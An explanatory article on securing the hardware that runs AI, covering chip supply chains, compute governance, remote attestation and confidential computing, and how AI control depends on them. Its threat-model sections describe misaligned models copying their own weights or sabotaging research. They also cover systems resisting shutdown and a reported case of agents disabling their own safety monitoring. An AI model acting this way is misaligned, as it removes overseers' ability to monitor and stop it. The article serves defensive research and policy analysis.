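# Securing the Hardware That Runs AI: Chip Security, Access to Computing Power and the Control of AI Systems

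## What hardware runs AI systems, and who controls it?

Advanced AI systems run on specialised processors, usually many thousands of them working together in large data centres. AI hardware security is the protection of those processors and buildings against theft, tampering and misuse. It overlaps with compute governance, which is the use of access to computing power ("compute") to steer how people develop and use AI. Both affect the control of AI systems, meaning the ability of the people responsible for a system to see, limit and stop what it does. Every model needs a physical machine to run, and somebody owns that machine, houses it and pays for its electricity.

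### One model, from training to use

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the weights to compute an answer to a question.

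Engineers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2×10²¹ FLOP and that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. If an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip of the same period, sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, a training run of GPT-4's size would take about 1,600 years on one H100 and about a month on 20,000 of them.

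The H100 and Google's TPUs are accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. An accelerator multiplies numbers faster than ordinary memory can deliver them, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, on a thin silicon wiring layer that connects the two. The leading AI chips rely on a version of this packaging called CoWoS, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between memory and processor, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI.

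Even running a large model takes more than one chip. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would occupy thirteen of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a single copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Engineers split the model across chips joined by fast links, and a large group of chips joined this way is called a cluster. A terabyte also fits on a portable drive, so one person could carry off weights that thousands of chips took a month to produce, which explains much of the worry about theft.

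Accelerators work alongside a lot of ordinary computing equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists host processors, network switches and cards, storage, cooling and power delivery. The host processor is a conventional CPU that starts jobs and feeds data to the accelerators. Nearly all of these parts contain firmware, the low-level software that starts them up and controls their basic behaviour. Servers also commonly contain a small management computer that lets an administrator cut the power or replace the firmware remotely. The data centre's operator runs all of this equipment, and its staff control physical access to the building.

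When training ends, the developer copies the weights to the clusters that will serve customers. A user's question travels over the internet to one of these clusters, which sends back an answer. Each answer takes very little computing power compared with a training run, but the total is large. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

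### From the lithography machine to the user

The supply chain begins with the Dutch company ASML, which makes lithography machines that use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The most advanced chips depend on its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which no other company makes, as Sastry and colleagues noted. ASML reported sales of 535 systems and total revenue of €32.7 billion in 2025.

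The machines go to chip factories, where TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and America's Intel compete to make the most advanced processors. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Sastry and colleagues gave nearly the same figure for contract manufacturing of advanced chips in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including simple chips, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Intel has mostly made chips of its own design. Tom's Hardware reported that Intel bought the first of ASML's new EXE:5200B machines, an advanced EUV model.

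A finished accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and advanced packaging such as CoWoS, where TSMC again controls nearly all the capacity. The factory makes the processor about sixteen weeks before the chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Most of the remaining processor output went into other products, such as phones. Anyone who wanted to count AI chips as they are made would therefore do better to count them at the packaging line, which handles few other products.

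The four designers write their chips' firmware but own no leading-edge factories, so they pay TSMC to make the chips. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build Nvidia's and AMD's chips into servers, which they sell directly or through distributors and resellers. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

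OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud firms, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google is unusual because, for its Gemini models, it designs the chips, owns them, operates the data centres and develops the AI. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that consists of its own TPUs.

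The table sets out who can lay hands on a chip at each stage, and who can give it instructions from a distance.

| Stage | Who can touch the chip | Who can command it remotely |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography (ASML) | Nobody: the chip does not exist yet | Nobody |
| Fabrication and packaging (TSMC, memory makers) | Factory staff, over about four months | Nobody: the chip is not yet in service |
| Design (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon) | Staff who test samples and examine returns | The designer, through firmware updates and, on some products, feature licences |
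| Server assembly | Assembly workers and shippers | The server maker, through updates to the server's own firmware |
| Distribution and resale | Warehouse staff and shippers | Usually nobody: the machine is off |
| Data centre (cloud firm or other owner) | Technicians, guards and contractors | The operator's administrators, who control power, network, firmware and job scheduling |
| AI developer renting the chips | Usually nobody on its staff | Its engineers, who load weights and start and stop jobs |
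| User of the model | Nobody | Nobody, except by sending requests to the model |

Whoever physically holds a chip has the most control over it. Sastry and colleagues point out that the holder can shut everyone else out by unplugging the chip's network cable or power. Anyone with remote control over the chip generally keeps it only as long as the holder leaves the chip connected and keeps installing updates. This matters for AI companies that rent their chips. OpenAI's engineers can stop a job by command, but if the command failed, they would depend on whoever runs the building to unplug the machines.

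Chip designers keep some influence after a sale. Some firms sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain chip features remotely, and some chips load only approved software, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But the paper also found that neither exporters nor US officials had a reliable way of knowing who possessed a chip once it had left the United States. It cited a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, with a Malaysian shell company as the official customer. The chips stayed in a Malaysian data centre until inspectors had seen them, and were then sent to China.

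### Why policy fastened on computing power

Governments could in principle influence AI through its data, algorithms, researchers or hardware. Tim Hwang was among the first to draw attention to hardware, in 2018. The United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. In February 2024, Sastry, Heim and their co-authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities published the first full statement of the idea of influencing AI through its hardware.

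Sastry and colleagues started from the premise that what AI can do depends heavily on hardware. The computing power used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar had doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by buying more chips. Training a leading model therefore required gathering a large amount of hardware in one place. Sastry and colleagues argued that four properties of this hardware make it well suited to governance.

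Large clusters of AI chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a large data centre needs permits, power lines and up to several billion dollars. The case for detectability has grown stronger since 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. However, finding a data centre is much easier than learning what happens inside it. Sastry and colleagues conceded that satellite images cannot distinguish AI work from other computing, and that a determined government might build underground.

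Hardware is also excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. Two people also cannot use the same chip's full capacity at once. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and Sastry and colleagues recalled that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. But the power to exclude belongs to whoever has the chip, as the Malaysian case illustrates, so a government can use it only through that holder or by stopping the sale.

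Computing power is also much easier to measure than the talent of a research team. Using published chip speeds, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud firms already record chip-hours, hardware types and power draw for billing.

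Governments have used such figures as thresholds for regulation. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. GPT-4 falls between the two thresholds. Ansari stresses that regulators rely on the figures companies report about themselves and have no independent technical means of checking them. A FLOP total is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, since better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

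The last property is concentration. Belfield observed that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies, while the sensitive goods that nuclear export rules cover have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A rule that binds a few firms can therefore reach almost every advanced chip in the world. That could change, although in July 2026 analysts saw no threat to ASML's dominance from China's own machines (Liu, 2026, *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*).

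Based on these properties, Sastry and colleagues proposed that governments could use compute governance to see who is building what, allocate computing power to beneficial projects, and enforce rules. They also explained why regulating the use of finished models would not be enough. Training a leading model is far harder to hide than running one. A single copy runs on relatively few chips, so a regulator would struggle to find every copy, and thieves or leakers could spread more.

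They acknowledged that monitoring could expose private data and trade secrets, and that control over chips could concentrate power in a few governments and companies. They also acknowledged that some specialised models, such as those used in biology, might be dangerous despite needing little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a regulator who watched only those companies would miss most of it. The argument is strongest for the largest training runs, and much weaker for modest ones or for copies of models already in circulation.

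### Two aims, one set of tools

People want secure AI hardware for two reasons. An operator wants to keep control of its own AI system, so it needs to know what software its machines are running, stop thieves from copying the weights, and be able to halt the system if it misbehaves. A state wants to decide who may build or run powerful AI. Belfield describes how governments could use the scarcity of advanced chips to do this, by allowing only developers who accept oversight to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run.

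The two aims use many of the same tools. According to CNAS, Google uses a hardware-based check to confirm remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. A regulator could in principle ask for the same kind of proof about someone else's chips. CNAS adds that developers protecting their model weights and governments building policy functions into chips face much the same threats, so research for one purpose helps the other.

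But the chip's owner has a different role in each case. When an operator guards its own system, its technicians and guards help protect it, and the opponent is an intruder, a corrupt employee or perhaps the AI system itself. When a state restricts chips that it has allowed someone to buy, the opponent may be the owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it. CNAS warned that commercial security mechanisms typically lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access, so protection good enough for a careful cloud company may be useless against a hostile buyer.

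The aims can also conflict. If a government can switch off a company's chips, so can anyone who steals the government's key, which makes the chips less secure. The Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device from the US National Security Agency, is an earlier example. Its makers presented it as a security improvement, but it contained a back door that let officials read private data.

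## Why might control of an AI system depend on its hardware?

Some people who work on AI security make a stronger claim than that secure hardware would be useful. A safe future "routes through strong security and containment of frontier AI development", according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the mission statement of a non-profit group that works with AI companies, chip suppliers and data-centre operators. (SL5 is the highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined for AI developers.) If that is right, nobody can keep control of a powerful AI system without first securing the machines it runs on. The argument has four steps:

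1. The main tools for controlling a running AI system are programs: one monitors what the model does, another limits who may use it and for what, and another shuts it down.
2. Every program runs on a machine and depends on the layers of software and hardware beneath it.
3. Whoever commands a lower layer can alter or bypass the programs above it.
4. So these safeguards are no stronger than the hardware beneath them.

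Most safeguards are programs. Tools for monitoring and intervention are nearly ubiquitous on frontier systems, though developers apply them with varying rigour, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Some safeguards are not programs. Training may have taught a model to refuse some requests, a tendency that is part of its weights, and a technician can unplug the machine. But the weights are a file on that same machine, and the plug is hardware, so these exceptions do little to weaken the argument that control depends on hardware.

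Someone who controls a lower layer of a computer system can interfere with the layers above it. A monitoring program gets its data through the operating system, which shares out the machine's memory and processors among programs. The operating system depends in turn on firmware that starts before it. Someone who controls the operating system can therefore decide what data the monitor receives, or whether it runs at all. Even a monitor with no flaws of its own may then report that all is well when it isn't.

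Arbaugh and Farber (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, worked this out for ordinary personal computers. They argued that nobody can guarantee a layer's integrity, meaning that it is the intended program and unaltered, unless the machine has checked every layer below it and checks each new layer before starting it. Suppose the hardware, layer 0, is sound. If it checks layer 1 before starting it, then layer 1 is sound too and can check layer 2, and so on up to the monitoring program. If the machine skips a check, it can't guarantee the integrity of the unchecked layer or any layer above it. Arbaugh and Farber built a prototype for the IBM PC and found that the protection added surprisingly little overhead.

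The induction needs a starting point, though, and they presumed that the hardware was valid. The machine has no lower layer that could check the chip, so its user ends up trusting the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it.

One reason to start from hardware is that software and firmware offer attackers more openings and are relatively easy to modify, according to Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a report for the US standards agency NIST. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise warns that software-based monitoring may be easier to subvert than other methods. But if software is the easier target, a sensible attacker will try it first, and a better chip won't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password. The four steps limit how strong a safeguard can be, but they don't show that hardware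 is the part that usually fails.

Control also depends on the hardware that runs the safeguard, which can be separate from the hardware that runs the model. For example, a developer can run a monitor on a server that the model's machine cannot change. This helps as long as all of the model's output has to pass through that server before leaving the system.

### The copy that leaves its safeguards behind

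An attacker who cannot defeat the safeguards may be able to avoid them by stealing the model's weights, because monitoring and usage limits are part of the developer's service and are not copied with the weights. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, judged that the thief could then abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring" after obtaining chips to run it on and its architecture, the plan of how its weights fit together. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them.

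Running a stolen model is cheap compared with making one. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the pieces of words a language model processes), so $100 would pay for about 15 million words. It cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. A stolen model still has the refusals it learned in training, but whoever holds the weights can weaken those refusals by training the model further.

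Theft of a model is also very hard to reverse, because a developer can delete all its own copies without affecting those held elsewhere. RAND knew of one leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the strongest in the world at the time, and nobody could undo it.

Preventing theft requires hardware to keep data secret, whereas protecting a monitoring program requires it to keep the program unaltered. A machine can do one and fail at the other. For example, a chip that runs only approved software does little to prevent theft if an unencrypted copy of the model's weights sits on a storage drive in the next rack.

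### Four adversaries

How much depends on the hardware varies with who is attacking, and with what access they start.

**An outside thief** starts with no access to the system. The most capable thieves work for states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A thief who gets the weights escapes every safeguard on the stolen copy. The original usually keeps running as before under its developer's monitoring, which is one reason the developer might not notice the theft. Secure hardware helps if the weights are readable only inside the chip, because a copied file is then useless without the key. The building's guards, locks and network limits also make theft harder.

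**An insider**, such as an engineer or administrator, already has some of the access that the thief wants. Depending on the job, an insider could switch off a monitor, raise a usage limit, install altered firmware or copy the weights. Hardware can prevent some of this. If the chips run only software that carries the company's digital signature, an administrator acting alone cannot substitute another version. But somebody holds the signing key, so security still depends partly on the staff. Thiergart and colleagues propose requiring two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. Chips also cannot stop an engineer from revealing what they remember. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a brief conversation is enough to give away some of a laboratory's research insights.

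**The owner of the machine** may be a cloud company, a customer who bought the chips, or a state that bought or seized them. The owner could disconnect the chip, refuse updates, try to remove a usage limit that someone else built in, or open the chip to look for its keys, and would not need to hide the work. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) concluded that hardware meant to enforce rules on AI must resist physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Thiergart and colleagues note that chipmakers still leave physical attacks out of their threat models, which define the attacks a product should withstand.

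If two rival states agree to restrain their AI development and monitor each other's chips, suspicion that one of them has subverted the monitoring may be enough to undermine the agreement, even if neither has, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI.

An AI system acts through the access that people have given it, such as accounts, tools and permission to write and run code. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models, whose behaviour departs from what their developers intended, as "a distinct form of insider threat" that might sabotage research or copy their own weights outside the facility. They expect defences against states to cover much of this danger, but their draft includes no measures specifically for it.

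A model cannot open a server or steal a drive, so a chip that a hostile owner could compromise within a week might still be secure against the model running on it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for limits in the circuitry that no software can bypass or modify, on the grounds that software access controls are vulnerable to an insider who already has authorisation. But a model could persuade or deceive a person into acting for it, and the defender would then face a human insider again.

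In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out assigned tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Secure hardware alone probably would not have prevented this, because the agents changed software rather than attacking a chip. A chip that verifies software can confirm that the company approved a program, but not that the approval was wise. If an agent's change passes through the company's normal process, the chip will still run the weakened version.

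A monitor that the agents had no permission to change would have helped more. Withholding that permission is mainly a decision about access, which the company has to make before hardware can enforce it. The company could then put the monitor on a separate machine, or make the machine running it reject any change not approved with a key that a person holds.

### Is secure hardware really a precondition?

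Control of an AI system does not strictly require hardware that is secure against every attacker. Developers routinely monitor, restrict and withdraw their models on ordinary commercial hardware. According to the SL5 Task Force, current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5, and probably won't before AI automates much of AI research. Developers' commands still work because most of the people and systems involved are not trying to subvert the machine, or lack the means to.

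A safeguard fails against any adversary that can take over a layer beneath it, such as the hardware, and finds the effort worthwhile. Ordinary cloud security may be enough for a customer-service model that few people want to steal. It is unlikely to be enough for the case that most concerns Thiergart and colleagues, a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, because a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the laboratory's models.

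Even against a state, a trustworthy owner with locked doors and good guards can keep attackers away from a chip that would not withstand them. Supporters of the precondition argument could reply that guarded buildings are part of hardware security, and on a broad definition they are. But the argument is then only that someone reliable has to hold the machine, which is less interesting. The stronger claim, that the chip must resist the person holding it, applies mainly where the holder is the adversary, as under export rules or an agreement between rivals.

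Secure hardware is not enough to control an AI system. A model can behave badly on a perfectly protected chip, and the protection will then keep outsiders from interfering. The chip can confirm that it loaded the weights the developer approved, but not how a model with those weights will behave. Secure hardware also cannot ensure that a monitor is effective. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that developers who use a monitor's output as a training signal risk making the monitor less reliable, and secure hardware would still run the monitor even if it no longer caught much.

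Checking programs one at a time can also miss a danger that comes from combining them. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current AI chips have no defence against someone who extracts data by combining operations that are each authorised.

Weak hardware security is tolerable for some models. Losing control of a harmless model matters little. If a model's weights are already public, there is no reason to protect them from theft, and RAND sees no remaining value in securing particular copies. But the four-step argument still applies to everyone who relies on the model. A hospital that runs a public model, for example, still needs to know that nobody has altered its copy and to be able to turn that copy off.

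O'Gara and colleagues would therefore aim hardware rules at the few developers working on the most capable systems. These rules would not affect most computing, because high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

### What a shutdown promise needs from the machine

Shutdown is the safeguard that most clearly depends on hardware. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide the development of its in-house AI models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). It reflects growing concern in the industry about keeping future AI under human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's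 *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

Even if a future Microsoft model complied perfectly with shutdown orders, its operators would still rely on the machines running it. Those machines must be able to tell a genuine order from a forged one, or an attacker could switch off a service that people depend on. The order must also reach every copy. Many copies of a popular model may be running in several data centres, so the operators need an accurate record of which chips are running what. The copies must then stay off. Data-centre software commonly restarts jobs that stop unexpectedly, so that they recover from server failures, and it could restart the model in the same way.

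If a model does not comply with an order to shut down, the order has to take effect at a layer the model cannot change. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several challenges for off-switches, including systems that act to prevent their own shutdown. It also describes hardware that could block or halt a job that fails an authentication check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small off-switches into each chip. The crudest method is to cut the power, which stops the model on that machine however it behaves.

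Crude methods have serious drawbacks, however. Shutting down a whole chip stops everything on it, including harmless work, and the switch becomes a single point of failure, as *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* notes. If the system was driving a vehicle, something else has to take over. Between states, the losses are greater. *The Closing Window* considers a last resort in which governments power off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, but each country would give up the economic benefits of running AI on those chips.

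Models that accept shutdown are useful because their operators can stop one task, save the work and leave everything else running. The operators then need to cut the power, which is more disruptive, only if a model doesn't comply. Microsoft is also better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic to back a promise of shutdown with control of the hardware, because it owns large numbers of chips, while they rent most of theirs. None of these measures would stop a stolen copy, because the thief could train the model to resist shutdown and would control the power supply.

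## How does a chip prove what it is running?

An AI developer that rents chips usually has no staff in the building that houses them. It can load a monitoring program onto a rented machine, but the building's operator could have altered the software underneath. The chip industry addresses this problem with confidential computing, which combines a trusted execution environment (TEE) with remote attestation. A TEE is a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. In remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of its identity and the software it has loaded, and a distant party can check that statement.

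Attestation and a TEE are each of little use alone. The developer needs attestation to distinguish a real TEE from a program imitating one, and needs the TEE to stop the operator from changing the software a second after the chip signs the statement.

### From the factory to the signed report

Attestation relies on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

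Nvidia has published only an outline of how its chips use these tools. Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out much of the rest for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) by reading Nvidia's patents and open-source drivers and intercepting traffic between its software and the chip.

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different private key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can change the key later, and only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. This key is the chip's root of trust, meaning that all its other security checks depend on it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

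When the machine starts, the chip goes through secure boot, which uses the same layer-by-layer checking as Arbaugh, Farber and Smith's prototype for the IBM PC. A small program fixed in the silicon checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, and each piece then checks the next. Some boards carry a separate security chip that also checks the first piece.

Secure boot stops the chip from running firmware that Nvidia never signed. But a remote developer can't learn from it which signed version the chip loaded, and an old version may have a known flaw. The chip therefore also measures its software by recording a hash of each component. The H100 mixes some of these hashes with its fused secret to derive another private key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. A chip running different firmware would derive a different attestation key.

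To get a report, the developer sends the machine a challenge containing a fresh random number. In simplified form, the machine's reply is:

(R, σ, C), where R = (n, k, v, m) and σ = Sign(a, R)

Here R is the report, *a* is the private attestation key, σ is the signature made with that key, and C is a chain of certificates.

| Part | Contents | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| n | The random number from the challenge | An attacker could resend a report recorded before tampering with the machine |
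| k | A temporary public key, whose private half never leaves the protected area | An attacker could forward a healthy machine's report and collect the secret sent in reply |
| v | The versions of the firmware and driver | The verifier would not know which approved hashes to compare, and might accept a version with a known flaw |
| m | Hashes of the loaded software and its settings | An altered program would pass |
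| σ | The signature | Anyone could edit a report or invent one |
| C | The certificates | An attacker could sign with a homemade key, since nothing would tie the key to a genuine chip |

In practice, the main processor and the GPU each sign their own report, and the temporary key is usually sent with the main processor's report. The H100 GPU's report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component.

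The verifier, a program acting for the developer, first checks the certificates. On the H100, a chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to a root certificate that Nvidia signed itself. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the others. Then it checks the signature on the report and compares the hashes with a signed list of approved values that Nvidia publishes. If any hash doesn't match, the chip fails the check.

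Nvidia fuses the key into the chip, signs the firmware, issues the certificates and publishes the approved hashes. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the proof therefore works only for someone who trusts Nvidia. An employee, thief or government that controlled Nvidia's signing keys could produce altered firmware that passes every check. A developer that already buys Nvidia's chips may accept this risk, but a rival state probably would not.

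Outsiders also have few ways to inspect the system. When Gu and colleagues switched an H100 into its protected mode and read its control registers, 99.78% of the fields returned zero because a firewall now hid them. Another 1,042 fields returned values, but no public document explains what most of them do. Ansari names OpenTitan and Caliptra as open designs for a root of trust. Outsiders can examine such designs, but they would still need to know that the factory had built the chip to match.

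### Releasing the key to a model

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a cloud company's machine without letting the cloud company copy the weights. It encrypts the weights, uploads the encrypted file, and leaves the decryption key with a key broker, a server outside the cloud company's control. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes what follows in seven steps, which come down to these:

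1. The cloud company's machine starts the approved software in a TEE, and a small program inside asks the broker for the key.
2. That program collects signed reports from the main processor and the GPU and sends them to the broker.
3. The broker passes the reports to an attestation service, which compares them with known-good values. The service can delegate some of the checking to Nvidia or Intel.
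4. If everything matches, the broker returns a token, which the program exchanges for the key.
5. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected memory, and the model starts.

If an administrator at the cloud company has altered the software, its hash no longer matches and the broker does not release the key, so the administrator has only an encrypted file.

This arrangement also helps prevent weights from being used without their safeguards. The developer can approve only software that includes its monitor, so the weights never become readable on a machine without one. The developer can also retire a model by setting the broker to refuse every request, so that no machine can start a new copy. But copies that are already running have the key and will keep running until somebody stops them.

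According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the check typically happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual answers. But a startup report cannot reveal a later break-in. The developer could demand new reports at intervals, though an intruder might copy the weights before the next one.

### How much goes inside the protected area

Chipmakers draw the boundary of the protected area in different places. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) puts it around part of a single program. The operating system stays outside, so the developer has to trust only the processor and a fairly small amount of code. But programmers usually have to adapt their software to SGX, and its early versions had far too little protected memory for a large model.

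Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud companies run many of these on one server. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate temporary key, which keeps out the company's administrators and the software that manages the server. Ordinary programs run unchanged, but the protected area now includes a complete operating system, and a flaw in it could expose everything else inside.

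A report on a whole virtual machine may also reveal little about the program that handles the weights. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that attests the individual application as well, inside a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H200 attached. The extra check added only about 1% to attestation time.

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP protect the main processor, but a model's weights are in the accelerator while the model runs. Nvidia introduced the first commercial protection for GPUs with the H100. The GPU and its driver, which runs inside a protected virtual machine, agree on a shared secret and use it to derive separate keys for the channels between them. They encrypt data before sending it over the PCIe connection between the GPU and the main processor, where the operator could otherwise read it.

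Data inside the GPU must be unencrypted for the chip to compute with it. Gu and colleagues explain that a firewall blocks the rest of the machine from accessing the GPU's memory. An attacker who opened the chip package and probed the memory directly would bypass the firewall, but Nvidia's threat model does not cover such attacks. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection, and researchers have found flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP, which protect virtual machines.

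### From one GPU to a rack

A frontier model needs dozens of chips, so protecting only one GPU at a time would be of little use to the developers with the most valuable weights. Nvidia's first software for the H100 had this limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) still described GPU confidential computing as unable to handle multi-GPU workloads, but that description is now out of date.

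Nvidia has extended the protection in stages. A mode called Protected PCIe covers Nvidia's servers with eight H100s or H200s. Gu and colleagues report that it encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs but leaves the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted for speed. Someone who could tap those connections might be able to read the data. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts NVLink, for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs.

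The generation after that, Rubin, extends the boundary to a whole rack. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs and 36 main processors form a single protected domain, according to Nvidia's description of its confidential computing products. Nvidia lists the chips as "in full production". It promises speeds close to those of an unprotected rack but gives no rack-scale measurements.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on the same server of eight B200s with confidential computing on and then off. They work at Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in the result, as its name suggests, but they report unfavorable figures as well as favorable ones. The table shows lost output for running models and extra time per step for training.

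| Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|
| Running an 8-billion-weight model on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Running a 72-billion-weight model on one GPU, adapted software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Running a 229-billion-weight model on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| The same model on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
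| Training two models of just over 40 billion weights on eight GPUs | 11% and 13% |
| Training one of those models with 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The GPU does arithmetic at nearly full speed with or without protection. Much of the slowdown comes from the processor having to encrypt every command it sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of 12.25. One common program for running models sends roughly 185 commands for each step of text generation, so protection adds about 2.3 milliseconds per step. An unprotected step took 4.5 milliseconds in their test, which makes a protected step about 50% longer. Bundling the commands together avoids most of this delay. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, it cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

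Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced bandwidth by between 10% and 18%, a loss that better software can't remove. The resulting slowdown depends on the share of time the chips spend exchanging data. They exchange a lot during training and while processing a user's question. Encryption therefore slows short answers proportionally more than long ones, because processing the question takes up more of the total time.

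Nvidia's own tests on the B300 are consistent with this. The company advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance, but its results for a 397-billion-weight model show losses of 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous users and the length of their questions, and most exceed 2%.

For anyone serving a finished model on rented hardware, a slowdown of a few per cent is a small sacrifice for keeping the weights from the hardware's owner. Protection is harder to accept for training. A 13% slowdown would stretch a 30-day run to about 34 days, and the slowdown probably increases as the cluster grows beyond one server. On the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, protection blocks the direct route between the memory of GPUs in different servers, so data has to go through both servers' main processors over the slow encrypted path. They did not measure the effect. A newer standard, TDISP,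 would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected boundary, but the hardware and driver support it needs was still incomplete in 2026.

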